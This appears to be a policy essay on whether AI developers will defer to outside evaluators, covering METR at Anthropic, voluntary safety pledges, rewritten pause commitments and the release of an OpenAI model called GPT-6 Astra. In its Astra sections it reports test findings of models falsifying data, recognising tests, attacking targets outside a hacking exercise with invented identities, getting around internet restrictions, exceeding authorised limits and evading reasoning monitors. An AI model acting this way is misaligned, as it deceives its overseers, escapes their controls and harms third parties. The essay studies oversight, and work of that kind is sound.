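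None of the Forum's five minimum conditions requires a board to follow the evaluator's recommendations, even though many of the signatories were worried about AI's dangers. They may have thought a short list was more likely to be adopted, and they said the list was incomplete.

Publication alone is probably too slow to affect many decisions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR investigated for eleven weeks and published its report after all three had finished training. When models follow each other that closely, even an evaluator that published every three months could easily warn about one model only after the company had used it to help build the next. An evaluator that finds an urgent danger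 therefore needs a way to make the company respond within days.

### Why developers keep the decision

Anthropic says it wants evaluators so that it can be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making", which assumes that Anthropic will keep making those decisions. There is a reasonable case for leaving them with the company, since it knows its systems better than a visiting team does and will have to answer for an accident. If evaluators shared the decision, managers could blame them for approving a model that later caused harm. Evaluators can also be wrong. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration before they saw Anthropic's data, according to Mowshowitz, and they remained unsure what some of the data meant.

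If METR could only block models, Anthropic would remain responsible for everything it chose to release. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret the same evidence, so METR's uncertainty is a better reason to limit its power to block models than to refuse it that power altogether.

The companies also worry that evaluators who have seen their methods might share those methods with a rival, and Anthropic adds that malicious actors could use some of the information. These are good reasons to limit what evaluators publish, but they have little to do with who decides whether a model is released, because an evaluator can announce "do not release this model" without revealing anything about how the company built it.

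Secrecy strengthens the case for letting evaluators make binding rulings. If METR could publish all its evidence, customers, journalists and legislators could judge it for themselves and press Anthropic to act. When Anthropic removes that evidence, they have only METR's conclusion, which Anthropic can dispute with its own. If Anthropic had promised to obey METR's ruling, outsiders would only need to know whether it had done so.

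The lack of agreed standards is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI has said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, which is sensible when nobody has established how to evaluate an AI company from the inside. It would be reckless to give an evaluator unlimited power to stop releases based on tests that experts do not yet trust. But developers have to make the same decisions with the same unreliable tests, and they lose money whenever they delay a release.

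### A limited power to stop

A developer could begin by letting an evaluator suspend a model's internal use or release for two weeks by telling the board that it had found a serious danger. The suspension would end unless the board extended it, and directors who let it end would have to publish their reasons. The evaluator could suspend the model without first proving it was dangerous, and a mistaken suspension would delay the company by two weeks. Because the board would keep the final decision, the developer would be pledging to defer to the evaluator only for those two weeks.

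Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its most advanced new models in research, so it would lose little by letting METR extend the wait if METR found a problem. METR would also need to get access to each model early enough to test it within the 14 days.

A temporary suspension would address Amodei's fear better than publication does. If a group of agents could take over much of the internet, an accurate report three months later would be of little use. An evaluator with access to the company's internal systems might see warning signs early enough to act, but under the reported terms it would have to persuade managers who might disagree or be in a hurry.

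Anthropic's detailed terms would not satisfy critics of company-chosen evaluators. A month before Anthropic announced them, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants.

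METR's published criticisms are evidence against the idea that these ties make it useless. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR's staff said publicly that the company's risk report had understated the acceleration. But these criticisms cannot disprove the charge that METR's authority is revocable. Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors represent a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The company could remove even a contractual right to suspend a release by ending the contract, unless it had also given up the power to do so quickly.

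Mother Jones makes a similar objection to OpenAI's agreements. Its reporter argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what the evaluators examine or be able to set different terms for each of them. This is partly an argument for common rules and partly for taking the choice of evaluator away from developers.

Legislators could do some of this without giving anyone a veto. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. They could read the evidence without revealing it to rival developers and, unlike METR, could ask for more without Anthropic's permission.

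## How far AI developers have kept their voluntary safety pledges

Embedded evaluators began work at Anthropic and OpenAI only in the autumn of 2026, so there has been little time to see how either company treats a finding it dislikes. But developers have been making other safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have checked some of them. These promises show what developers will do, and what they will give up, when nobody can force them to keep their word, though none was a promise to obey an evaluator.

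### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following July. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

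In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

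The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The companies may have broken fewer of their promises than the average of 53% suggests, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Describing defences against theft in detail might help thieves. Some companies needed permission to disclose what they had shared with governments. Others mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

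The scores could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues had to rely on each company's own account of what it did. A company might have done the same things without promising anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, which would help show what they had changed.

The original wording was also open to dispute, because the first seven companies made their commitments only for models more powerful than any then available. A company that never built such a model could say the commitments had never applied to it.

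The same scoring method would work badly for a pledge to obey confidential rulings, because a company that published nothing about the rulings would score 0 whether it obeyed them all or ignored them all.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised safety frameworks by early 2025. They agreed to define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These are if-then commitments, and each company sets its own conditions.

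Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen had not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

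Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most of the companies could have promised much more without devising new practices. The grades measure what companies wrote down, and some companies may do more in practice.

Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether it pauses or not. A lack of recorded breaches is therefore weak evidence that developers keep their promises.

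Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. An outside evaluator who found a serious danger at such a company might not know which manager could stop the release, or who could overrule that manager. A pledge to accept the evaluator's judgement would have to specify both before the evaluator first ruled on a release.

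### Two promises that the companies rewrote

Stelling and colleagues say that some companies have weakened their frameworks without explaining why. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, gave reasons for two of the most important changes.

| | Earlier promise | Amended promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | From 2023: pause training or delay release whenever the company lacks the safeguards that its policy requires for a model | From February 2026: no promise to pause if the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors |
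| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | From December 2023: deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, the company rates as medium or lower | From April 2025: require sufficient safeguards for high-risk models, but possibly relax this if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI argued that a rival's release could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and so reduce the benefit of OpenAI's own safeguards. It said it would adjust those safeguards only after confirming that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would still keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

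80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation, treats OpenAI's clause as proof that companies have written competitive pressure into their own rules. That reading is fair, but the summary leaves out OpenAI's conditions, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

Both companies had a point about competition, since a developer that stops alone loses business and may not make anyone much safer. But they already had competitors when they made the original promises, and an unconditional promise to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing is expensive. Neither company had to break its promise, because each could change the text. They could change a pledge to obey an evaluator just as easily, unless it included a notice period or gave someone else a say in amendments.

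### The release of GPT-6 Astra

80,000 Hours says that OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model even though testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe. The testers' published findings are more limited than this account.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, summarises Apollo Research's tests. Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra, and for two of those days it had fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

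Apollo believed that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, which looked like a great improvement, "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A model is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intended. One reason for Apollo's view was the short testing period. The other was that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, in 41% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 51% at the highest. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

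Apollo was describing how little its own results showed. The published summary contains no judgement that Astra was unsafe and no request to delay it. Transformer, a publication that called the launch irresponsible, quoted Apollo's conclusion without the words about the limited evaluation window. Those words matter because OpenAI could have dealt with part of the problem by giving Apollo more time.

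The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. For example, it invented identities to trick software developers into accepting malicious code. Astra suspected that the targets were fake, and AISI was unsure how much this affected its behaviour. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research.

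OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. It said it had added monitoring for harmful behaviour whenever outside customers let Astra use tools. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public" because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions.

OpenAI based this partly on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models. In a simulation, Astra and Sol each produced a new next step for every task. An automated monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The gap was about as large when OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned being tested.

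This partly answers Apollo's concern, though a model could recognise a test without writing that it had. The comparison also shows only that Astra did better than Sol, and Astra may still not be safe enough. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI did not break a promise to Apollo or AISI by releasing Astra, because it had not agreed to accept their rulings. Even with such an agreement, Apollo's inconclusive result would have blocked the release only if the agreement required OpenAI to prove that Astra was safe.

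At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a new promise. Transformer quotes him as saying that OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a certain level", which he did not specify, and would withhold scaling until it regained confidence.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a new version of Astra. OpenAI reported, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new version showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have believed that the model was still within Pachocki's limit, but outsiders cannot check whether it was, because they do not know what the limit is.

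### Pauses that the companies chose

Both companies also held back work in 2026, to their own disadvantage. In August OpenAI paused some of its model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). 80,000 Hours says the pause affected the company's biggest training run and lasted a few weeks, and calls the decision admirable.

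In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision may have cost it only weeks of sales.

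Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January, and has continued small-scale research in the meantime. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

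Anthropic delayed training though it was not bound to, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. A company can therefore be more cautious than its written policy requires, but it can stop whenever it likes. Amodei describes the delay, like the 14-day wait, as an experiment.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify either Anthropic's delay or its 14-day wait, because they never saw the original November date and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the wait. The commentary accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to check both measures, though Anthropic has not announced that they will.

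Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A delay in training doesn't reduce a company's sales until the next model would have been ready. Anthropic may have given up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June of the same year. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

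OpenAI decided to pause its training and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic decided to delay its models and wait 14 days. None of the accounts mentions an outside evaluator ordering either company to stop. These decisions are evidence that developers will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But each company was acting on its own concerns, so the decisions don't show what it would do if an evaluator were worried and the company was not.

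The two Astra decisions suggest that OpenAI gives more weight to its own tests than to AISI's. It released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had seen the model exceed its authority in simulations, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a similar fault itself. The evidence is weak, because the fault may have been worse in GPT-6.1 and OpenAI had another security incident between the two decisions.

### Amodei's case for a law

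In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz calls conclusive. Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called for mandatory testing in June.

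Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and partly because he expects great benefits. He wants a regulator that could block a model's training, internal use or release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, and again before selling it. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds above which a model needed correspondingly better safety, though he proposes no figures in his essay.

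This would answer Anthropic and OpenAI's argument for weakening their promises, since their American rivals would have to stop too. It would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because the company would lose less business by being careful, though that does not make the argument wrong.

Mowshowitz supports several of the proposals but doubts they would have much force. The major developers already test their models and bring in outside testers, and he wants Amodei to explain what would follow from a bad result. He also asks who would decide whether a company's risk report was good enough. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and use another for their real decisions.

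Other critics compare the essay with Anthropic's lobbying. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company's lobbyists have sought minimal oversight. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, whereas the proposal in Amodei's essay would let states go further than federal law. Within days of the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws.

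The essay appears to propose stronger powers than the draft bill, since regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk without having to show that a disaster was imminent. But Amodei has not published a bill containing these powers, so legislators will have to guess how much of the essay Anthropic would support if they tried to make it law.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. According to Diario TI, the proposal relies on standards agreed among the companies and gives government no specific role. Tech Trenches notes that it includes no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body.
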